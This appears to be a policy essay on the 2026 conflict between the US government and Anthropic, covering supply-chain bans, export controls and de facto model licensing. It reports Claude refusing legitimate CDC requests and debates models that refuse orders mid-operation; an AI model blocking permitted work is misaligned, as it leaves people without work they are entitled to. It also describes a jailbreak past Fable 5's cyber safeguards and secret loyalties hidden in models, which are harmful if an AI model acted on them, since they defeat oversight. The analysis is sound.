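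The determination under section 3252 was much narrower than Hegseth's post and excluded Anthropic only from supplying products for national security systems. But on 5 March, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to apply the prohibition to every contract with a defence company.

Negotiations continued after 2 March, when Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

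No contract followed. In late March, a judge in California blocked the two directives and the designation under section 3252, but the other designation stayed in force and the department kept removing Claude from its systems. In September, the department said it had stopped using all Anthropic products, including in Maven, a military data analysis system built by Palantir.

### The government's reasons

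Michael's memorandum is the fullest early statement of the government's case, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes it at length. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, which would leave the department running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

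According to Michael, the risk grew as the negotiations went on. He said Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the department more than the law does, and then asked to approve operational decisions. In the final weeks, he said, it used private negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, during active military operations its leadership questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract clearly permitted.

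Michael later explained in a court declaration what he meant by an approval role. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have seen this as a concession, since otherwise the limits would have had no exceptions. But a commander could reasonably find it intolerable to have to phone a supplier during an attack.

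The complaint about a military operation rests on a remark that Michael attributed to an unnamed Anthropic executive. He said the executive had questioned whether Claude's use in the operation was appropriate while talking to another of the department's software suppliers. The operation was probably the US intervention in Venezuela, where the military had used Claude, as Axios reported in February. It is unclear whether the executive's concern was ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to it. Still, officials had some reason for alarm, because a supplier that had doubts about one operation might refuse to support a later one.

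The government also relied on a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident is evidence that a model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but poor evidence of sabotage.

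After dropping its claim about delivered models, the government argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". This argument is harder to dismiss, because training can shape a model in ways that tests miss. However, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other developer's. The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether it could trust the company.

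### OpenAI's contract

Hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department with AI. OpenAI accepted that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes. It said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it tied those limits largely to existing law and department policy and relied on its own technical safeguards to back them up.

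In a memo to staff on the day of the ban, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He wrote that the department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported President Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. The government later cited the memo in court as a sign of hostility, although the press published it only on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed his determination.

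The comparison supports part of each side's account. OpenAI's terms let the department decide what was lawful, while Anthropic's would have restricted it even where the law did not, which is what Hegseth said he objected to. But if the department could accept some language about surveillance and weapons, the gap between the companies was narrower than his accusation of "betrayal" suggests. Michael's email of 4 March also suggests this.

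### Motive in the Pentagon dispute

The officials' own words are the most direct evidence of a political motive. Both posts attacked Anthropic's ideology, and the memorandum counted the company's dealings with the press as part of the risk. The timing is also evidence, because the president and Hegseth announced the punishment days before anyone had completed the required findings. There was already bad feeling between the two sides. Amodei had urged associates to vote against Trump in 2024, and in October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

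The government's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The company described Amodei's talks with White House officials on 17 April as productive, and news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying the model.

The government has a reasonable answer on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and officials acted only after it refused a contract term the department was demanding from every AI supplier. In its court filings, the government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. It also pointed out that the department kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which would be odd if it had aimed to punish speech.

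This answer explains why the department wanted to stop buying Claude, which it could have done by ending its contracts. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The answer doesn't explain why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated civilian work. Officials may have wanted to punish a critic, or to discourage other suppliers from bargaining over military use. The second motive is less partisan, but neither is the kind of security reason the statute requires.

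### The June executive order

Mythos also changed the administration's general policy on AI. President Trump had promised to free AI developers from regulation, but after Anthropic announced the model in April, officials began working on a system for reviewing powerful models before release. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that the president was due to sign an order in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from Sacks and others. The main public objection was that reviews would slow American companies in their race with China. Twelve days later, the president signed a version that cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

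The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, requires security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

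The order moved influence away from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department that had tested models under public agreements with developers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. In April, the White House had asked for the resignation of the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier. Some officials, speaking anonymously, thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason, but the White House has not confirmed this.

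### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

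The order treated use of the models over the internet as something the department could control, although the department's own advisory opinions on remotely run software suggest otherwise. The government did not publish the order, so the legal theory behind it is unclear.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard to other developers would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block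 unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

A senior White House official described the day differently, telling Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

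The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic does not say who passed the report to the government. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration. More than a hundred cyber security leaders signed an open letter making a similar point.

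Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks negotiating. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter letting a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), he credited the work with "significant progress".

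Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The Atlantic Council reports that, in return, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for government testing.

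Lutnick gave two descriptions of what had happened. In the notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the usual export control concern that a product will reach people who should not have it. But in the post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute requires the government to approve an AI model before its release.

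### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered the model to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

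The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the June controls were not simply a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. It had signed the defence contract that Anthropic refused, and Altman had said that the June executive order "gets the balance right". The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the delay as evidence that Anthropic had not been singled out.

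The security concern was also plausible. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. An official who learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards could not have known immediately how much the method unlocked. The government withdrew the controls after Anthropic added a safeguard, which also suggests that it wanted the problem fixed.

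The government treated the companies differently, though. It asked OpenAI to delay a model the public had never used, and it ordered Anthropic to withdraw one already on sale, with almost no notice and no written explanation. OpenAI agreed after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation does not show that it felt free to refuse. Officials already in litigation with Anthropic may have been less patient with it, but there is no direct evidence of this comparable to the February posts.

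Poor preparation could explain much of the difference. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in remarks reported by PYMNTS that the government had dismissed the risks for so long that it had not hired the experts it needed. He said this led to an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models could be released.

### The framework and the licensing argument

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August, then told a handful of technology companies in a meeting that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry expected companies outside the meeting to avoid the reviews because they would know too little about them. A White House spokesperson defended the decision in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could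 be using AI framework*: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The White House also argued that national security tests could contain classified information.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. Secrecy about the rules for taking part is much harder to justify. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Altman did say in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

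In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October 2026, Adam Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. The public does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the administration.

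The president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced a developer to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited a release on request and then waited for clearance. Each step has an innocent explanation, but Conner thinks that together they taught developers to seek permission. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the president now decides which models may be released and who gets them first, with no authority from Congress and no published criteria.

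Some people on the right agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result was more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

According to Tillipman, the pressure comes from government purchasing. The large developers all sell to the government or want to, so an agency can score a bidder higher if its model has gone through the review, and later require the review for bidding. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, grew in roughly this way from guidance into a practical requirement and then into law. A national security memorandum issued within days of the June order already directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful,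 with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

The administration can fairly object to the word "licensing", because no rule requires a developer to get legal permission before releasing a model. Conner's evidence of compulsion is mainly one order and one request, both from June, and both models involved reached the public within weeks. But the Commerce Department can send another developer a letter like the one of 12 June at any time, and that risk puts pressure on developers to go through the review.

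A real licensing statute would at least contain criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. It would probably also let outsiders check whether officials treat critics and allies the same way. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August and sued to obtain it. It also asked for the documents naming the government's "trusted partners" and for records of the framework's legal basis. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all thirty records it had found, including the seven-page framework.

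## How a crisis power can be used to weaken critics and rivals

A government could use its powers over AI developers against political opponents in two ways. It could weaken a developer that criticises it or competes with its friends, or take control of a developer's model and use it against other people. The second depends more on how capable AI becomes and how many officials and engineers cooperate.

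### When the developer is the opponent

An official who wants to hurt a company still needs a lawful reason, so he would start with a power that requires a finding outsiders can't easily check. They rarely see the evidence behind it, but they can often see how the government treated other companies that posed the same risk, and whether an order goes further than the stated risk requires.

The most direct method is to exclude the company from government contracts. To do this, the official has to assert that its product endangers government systems and that no milder measure would be enough. The company loses its sales to agencies and some of its reputation with everyone else. In April 2026, four technology trade associations backed Anthropic in court. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) lists several features of the designation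 that they consider signs of pretext. The Defense Department called the risk urgent but planned to keep using Claude for six months. It applied the exclusion to every Anthropic product and every department purchase, and said it was still assessing whether the models contained hidden technical exploits.

The six-month period is weak evidence, since removing software from military systems immediately could be more dangerous than leaving it in for a while. The breadth of the exclusion is harder to explain, though the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation.

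An official can also force a product off the market by asserting that other people, typically foreigners, could use it to do harm. The company loses revenue for as long as the order lasts, and its customers learn that they can suddenly lose a tool they depend on. Outsiders can test that claim by checking whether rival products with the same abilities stayed on sale. Anthropic made this comparison in June, when it tested other models on the vulnerabilities that had worried the government. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a security agency may know of a weakness that it can't describe in public without helping attackers.

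Allocating scarce supplies could do more damage and attract less attention, though this use of the power is so far hypothetical. Officials would assert that chips, data centre capacity or electricity were scarce and critical to defence, then direct them first to a company doing defence work. If that company were a favoured rival, the critic would have to wait longer for its own supplies. It would keep its existing products and customers but might train its next model a year late, which could be ruinous in this industry. It might also have little to challenge in court, because the order would go to the chip supplier or the cloud company. To detect abuse, outsiders would need to find out who received the capacity and whether it was used for defence work.

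To demand information from a company, officials need only assert that they need it to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. Answering takes up engineers' and lawyers' time, but the greater harm to the company comes from what officials learn. They could find out who its customers are, how it protects its models and, if the request is broad enough, what its staff say to each other about the government. Questioning one company but not its competitors would be a sign of selective use, but the public would probably hear of it only if the company complained, because the Act makes most of the answers confidential.

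An official can threaten to use a power without asserting anything. Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but for three days the company had to negotiate as though he might. Anthropic's court complaint (2026) quotes an official's remark, which Axios published eleven days before the ban, about making sure the company "pays a price". At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer asked the government to promise not to retaliate before the next hearing. The government's lawyer said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Government lawyers have ordinary reasons not to bind a president, so his refusal doesn't show that anyone was planning a further step, but it left customers and investors unsure whether one would follow.

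Threats are the hardest method for outsiders to notice. The best sign is a sudden change in a company's position after a private meeting with officials, but even that may have an innocent explanation.

### The cost of a secondary boycott

To justify a secondary boycott, the official must claim that the supplier's product could reach government systems through other companies' work. The supplier then loses customers who have no complaint about it. Selective use is easier to see here than with most other methods, because outsiders can ask whether the boycott covers work unrelated to the stated risk.

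A boycott spreads mainly because contractors are cautious. The trade associations say that a company working for the Defense Department has to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" Companies use Claude to write code that ends up throughout their other software, and they often cannot tell afterwards which lines Claude wrote, so many would find it simpler to stop using it altogether.

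Suppose a contractor earns $1 billion a year from the department and thinks keeping Claude carries only a 1 percent chance of losing that business. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. If it values the expense and trouble of using another model at less than that, it will switch, even if it believes the boycott is illegal.

The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises court filings from March in which the company's executives estimated what the government's actions as a whole could cost it.

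| Business at risk | Amount | What the executives said |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | Immediate loss expected |
| All expected public sector business | More than $500 million a year | Could shrink substantially or disappear if defence contractors cut ties |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected revenue | The partner switched to a rival model |
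| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The executives estimated that the company as a whole could lose between hundreds of millions and multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. If those phrases mean at least $200 million and at least $2 billion, the low estimate is at least twice the average yearly value of the defence agreement and the high estimate is at least twenty times that value. Cancelling the agreement would save the government money, and the boycott would cost it almost nothing directly, because contractors would pay to replace Claude.

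The high estimate calls for caution because Anthropic was asking a judge for urgent protection and had a strong incentive to show a large loss. The last four rows of the table total about $300 million, but only $20 million of that concerns existing contracts that customers paused or reduced. The rest is business the company had hoped to win. Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of the company's customers.

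Both accounts could be true. Amodei described the legal reach of the department's letter, while the company's finance chief estimated what customers would do, allowing for the chance that each would read the ban as broadly as possible. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted the company with concerns. Most of the feared loss therefore came from uncertainty about what the government would punish. The US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the boycott on 26 March, so nobody knows whether the worst forecast would have come true.

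### When the developer is the instrument

To use an AI model against its opponents, a government would first have to obtain one on its own terms, through a contract without usage limits, an order under the Defense Production Act, or its own AI project. It would then remove any trained safeguards that made the model refuse. Next, it would connect the model to data about people or to a service they rely on for information, and someone would act on the results.

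Surveillance is probably the most immediate danger. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups, argue that agencies already buy sensitive data on Americans from commercial brokers. AI would let agencies use that data to track people's movements, monitor their speech and profile them at scale. According to the groups, no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. Their argument supports Amodei's objection to the "all lawful uses" clause.

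The groups cite press reports about two administrations. In 2023, VICE reported that the Department of Homeland Security was using an AI tool to analyse the social media of US citizens and refugees. In 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas". Officials would describe both as security work, and neither report shows that anyone used AI against an opposition party. But the State Department's plan suggests that a government can use AI to search for political opinions.

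A government could censor people in much the same way, by having a model read posts and choose which to remove. Slanting a model's answers wouldn't require a list of targets. A few engineers could change a model's training or instructions so that it described a candidate less favourably, and millions of users might get the new answer the same day. Users could catch a crude slant by asking other models the same question, if independent ones still existed.

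A leader who wants to take power illegally has always needed soldiers, police and civil servants, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect advanced AI to weaken this check, because leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a model that passes its safety tests, or a small group could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, persuasion and strategy for itself.

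A government needs much less help to weaken its opponents than to stage a coup. The table shows who has to cooperate at each step and how far AI could replace them.

| Step | Whose help the government needs today | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model without limits | Agency lawyers, purchasing officials and the developer's executives | Very little, since these people make legal decisions |
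| Remove trained safeguards | Engineers with access to the model's weights | Much of the technical work |
| Gather data | Data brokers, phone companies and other agencies | Little, since somebody still has to grant access |
| Search the data for opponents | Large numbers of analysts | Nearly all of them |
| Remove posts or slant answers | Moderators and engineers at the companies that run the services | Most of the reading and writing, but the companies still have to agree |
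| Arrest, prosecute or deport | Police, prosecutors, judges and guards | Paperwork, until machines can replace armed officers |

AI would replace more people in analyzing information than at any other stage. Reading a million citizens' messages once took a large staff, and the larger the staff, the more likely it is that somebody objects or talks to a journalist. AI changes much less about obtaining the model or acting on the results, because executives can still refuse to supply a model, officers can refuse to make an arrest, and judges can release a prisoner. Those refusals offer some protection against a coup, but a government can hurt an opponent without arresting anyone. A handful of officials could use a model to find a private message to leak or a reason to start a tax audit.

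According to a reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, and a model with goals of its own might keep the power for itself. That risk could well deter a coup, but it would do less to deter surveillance, where a model's mistakes would mostly hurt the people it watched.

A model that refused unlawful orders could restore some of the check that people now provide. But the Defense Department's objection to Anthropic's limits also applies to such a model. C4ISRNET's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. A model often has too little information to tell whether an order is lawful, so training it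 to refuse more readily will stop more abuses but also make it refuse more legitimate orders.

A single government AI project would remove several of the people in the table at once. There would be no outside executives to refuse to hand over the model, and users might have no independent model to compare it with. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but proposes safeguards for one. Under this proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model. Technical staff could dissent anonymously through a representative, and whistleblowers would have stronger legal protection. The paper also lists internal power grabs among the crises the project should plan for.

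Most of these safeguards address accidents and loss of control over the AI, and work less well against leaders who deliberately misuse a model. A dissent channel is useful only while there are staff to use it. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to automate some of its own research, within limits the board approves. The more research it automated, the fewer people could notice the misuse.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, partly so that no single group controls all of them. This helps only if some suppliers will refuse an improper demand. If a government excludes suppliers that limit how their AI can be used, only those that have agreed not to impose such limits will remain.

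### How punishing one firm moves others

President Trump's executive orders against law firms in March and April 2025 are the best recent evidence of how an industry reacts when a government punishes some of its members. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* describes why he chose each firm. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton during the 2016 campaign. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who investigated Russian interference in that election, and Susman Godfrey had represented a voting machine company that sued Fox News over false claims about the 2020 election.

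The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, barred the firms' employees from federal buildings and ended federal contracts. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. This rule resembles a secondary boycott because it gives contractors who want to keep their government business a reason to find other lawyers.

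At least nine law firms settled. Paul Weiss was already under an order, which the president withdrew after the firm promised tens of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work. For the others, the threat of an order was enough to make them settle. WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders* reports that, by the White House's count, the firms promised nearly $1 billion in free legal services, or roughly $100 million each, for causes the administration supports.

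Of the thirteen firms, nine settled and four sued. All four won, each before a different district judge. Settling may still have been reasonable, because several of the firms that sued said the orders would effectively bankrupt them, and clients can leave long before a judge rules. But some of the firms that settled lost prominent lawyers, who saw the deals as capitulation.

The government says the president was lawfully using his authority over security clearances and acting against racial discrimination at the firms. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the district judges had overstepped because they "clearly didn't like the content" of the orders, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026). Paul Clement, who represents the firms, argued that the president had bypassed the 13-step analysis the executive branch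 typically uses for security decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). Departures from normal procedure are among the few signs of selective use that outsiders can check without seeing secret evidence.

The appeals are apparently still undecided. On 2 March 2026, the Justice Department told the appeals court in Washington that it would drop them, but it reversed itself within a day. Three judges heard the case on 14 May. On 19 November, Clement spoke of the panel's decision as still to come and said that the administration might take the case to the Supreme Court (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

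The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's punishment had a similar effect on other AI companies. OpenAI signed its defence agreement within hours of the ban, but it might have accepted those terms anyway. The trade associations warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk, and 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would chill professional debate. Yet they all raised these concerns publicly, in a case against the government. A joint brief gives an association's member companies some protection, since they don't have to sign it individually.

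The law firms' decisions also affected Anthropic. WilmerHale represents the company in its lawsuit, and Perkins Coie represents the free speech group FIRE and the other civil liberties organisations that joined its brief supporting Anthropic (FIRE, 2026). If the two firms had settled in 2025, they might have been less willing to take on a case against the same administration a year later.

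## The view that elected governments must be able to override AI companies

People who defend the government's power over AI developers worry about a different abuse, that a company nobody elected could decide what the country's armed forces may do. The Defense Department's leaders made this case throughout their dispute with Anthropic, as did the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal, as its senior fellow Thayer notes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic at the same stage, including some from former heads of the armed services and from Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary.

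### Who decides how the country fights

The argument starts from accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. In February 2026, Emil Michael told reporters that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He called the attempt "not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Hegseth had already made this position policy in the department's January AI strategy, where he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026).

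One objection is that elected governments had agreed to Anthropic's limits. Some of the contracts dated from the Biden administration, as SecurityWeek reports, and the Trump administration signed another in July 2025. The limits also applied only to Anthropic's product, so the department could use other companies' products in any way the law allowed. Tuccille (2026), in *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, argues that sellers may attach conditions and buyers may decline to buy, but officials may not punish a business for refusing to sell them what they want.

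Defenders can reply that a government must be free to change its mind about what it buys, and that few companies make leading AI models. If all of them adopted the same limits, their terms of service would work much like a law that no legislature had passed. This worry is serious, but it doesn't describe what happened in 2026. Hegseth said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. With those suppliers available, the democratic argument justified replacing Anthropic but did not require overriding it.

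Another objection is that the executive itself decides what counts as lawful. DefenseScoop described the department's demand as covering any purpose the department "deems" lawful. Michael answered that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations and the department complies. Defenders would add that courts can stop an agency that gets the law wrong.

That answer works well where the law is clear, but less well for the two uses in dispute. On surveillance, it does not resolve Amodei's objection, made to CBS News and quoted by the online magazine Pirate Wires, that the law has not "caught up" with AI. People under secret government surveillance also rarely know enough to sue. On autonomous weapons, Michael pointed to the department's own regulations, which its leaders can change without a vote in Congress. In his January strategy, Hegseth also told Michael's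 office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted to reduce delays in testing, contracting and data sharing, and did not mention the weapons rules, but the board shows how easily the department can set aside its own policies.

Some of Anthropic's supporters also dislike leaving these limits to companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed the company in court. But its *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to a system in which Americans' privacy depends on "closed-door contract negotiations" and "the whims of private companies", and blames Congress for failing to pass privacy protections. Someone can therefore share the department's fear of corporate power and still conclude that Congress, not the executive, should set the limits.

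### A supplier that might refuse in a crisis

The practical argument is that a supplier that sets its own limits on how its AI is used could fail the military during a war. Hegseth planned to use AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had asked himself "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next war. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model that the department allowed in classified settings. Michael said the department's leaders were shocked to realise how much they might depend on one supplier.

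In early December 2025, Michael put an extreme case to Amodei in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael's later account, in SecurityWeek, makes the company sound more flexible. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missiles and for a swarm of drones, but he decided that exceptions could not work because he couldn't predict everything the department might use AI for over the next twenty years.

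This is a better argument than the missile story. Nobody writing a list of forbidden uses can foresee every situation, and the officer who discovers a gap may be under attack at the time. Laws and military regulations have gaps too, but an officer who is unsure what the law allows can ask a government lawyer instead of a supplier.

Anthropic responds that it could not have stopped an operation, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed. If the military broke the terms, Anthropic could only complain or sue, and the model would keep running.

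This answer doesn't rebut Thayer's version of the argument, because his version doesn't require anyone to intend sabotage. He argues that a supplier's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" is itself an operational risk. A company that believes a use is wrong may train its next model to avoid it, and the model may then refuse similar, legitimate uses. The appeals court in Washington accepted part of this reasoning.

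Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that if Claude was unreliable, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing instead of invoking a rarely used statute. The government replied that ending its own contracts would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. The California court was not persuaded. Michael's risk memorandum had not mentioned subcontractors, and existing rules already prohibit contractors from awarding subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to debarred companies.

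The government's worry may be better founded than the court acknowledged. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor could argue that an ordinary Claude subscription is one. Still, this would only justify keeping Claude out of particular military systems.

Critics also say the department contradicted itself when it threatened both to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to ban it. Michael's remarks to Fortune suggest a reply. If the military depends on an unreliable supplier, it can either take away the supplier's freedom to refuse or stop depending on it. Carrying out either threat would have reduced the same risk, so Hegseth could sensibly have made both on the same day.

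This makes the threats consistent, but it does not show that either was necessary. Hegseth had ordered the department in his January strategy to build its AI systems from parts it could replace quickly. Doing so would also have reduced its dependence on Claude without penalizing anyone, although it would have taken longer.

### Trust in products that nobody can fully inspect

A military buyer can take a missile engine apart and test the pieces, but nobody can tell from an AI model's weights how it will behave in every situation. The government relied on this difference from its first court filing in March, in which it argued that Anthropic's access to military infrastructure would bring "unacceptable risk" into the department's supply chains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. A buyer that cannot verify a product can reasonably ask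 whether it trusts the maker, much as governments vet employees before showing them secrets.

Anthropic's frequent warnings about the dangers of AI have helped its opponents here. In November, Foretek (2026) reported that a think tank aligned with the president had urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats frontier models pose.

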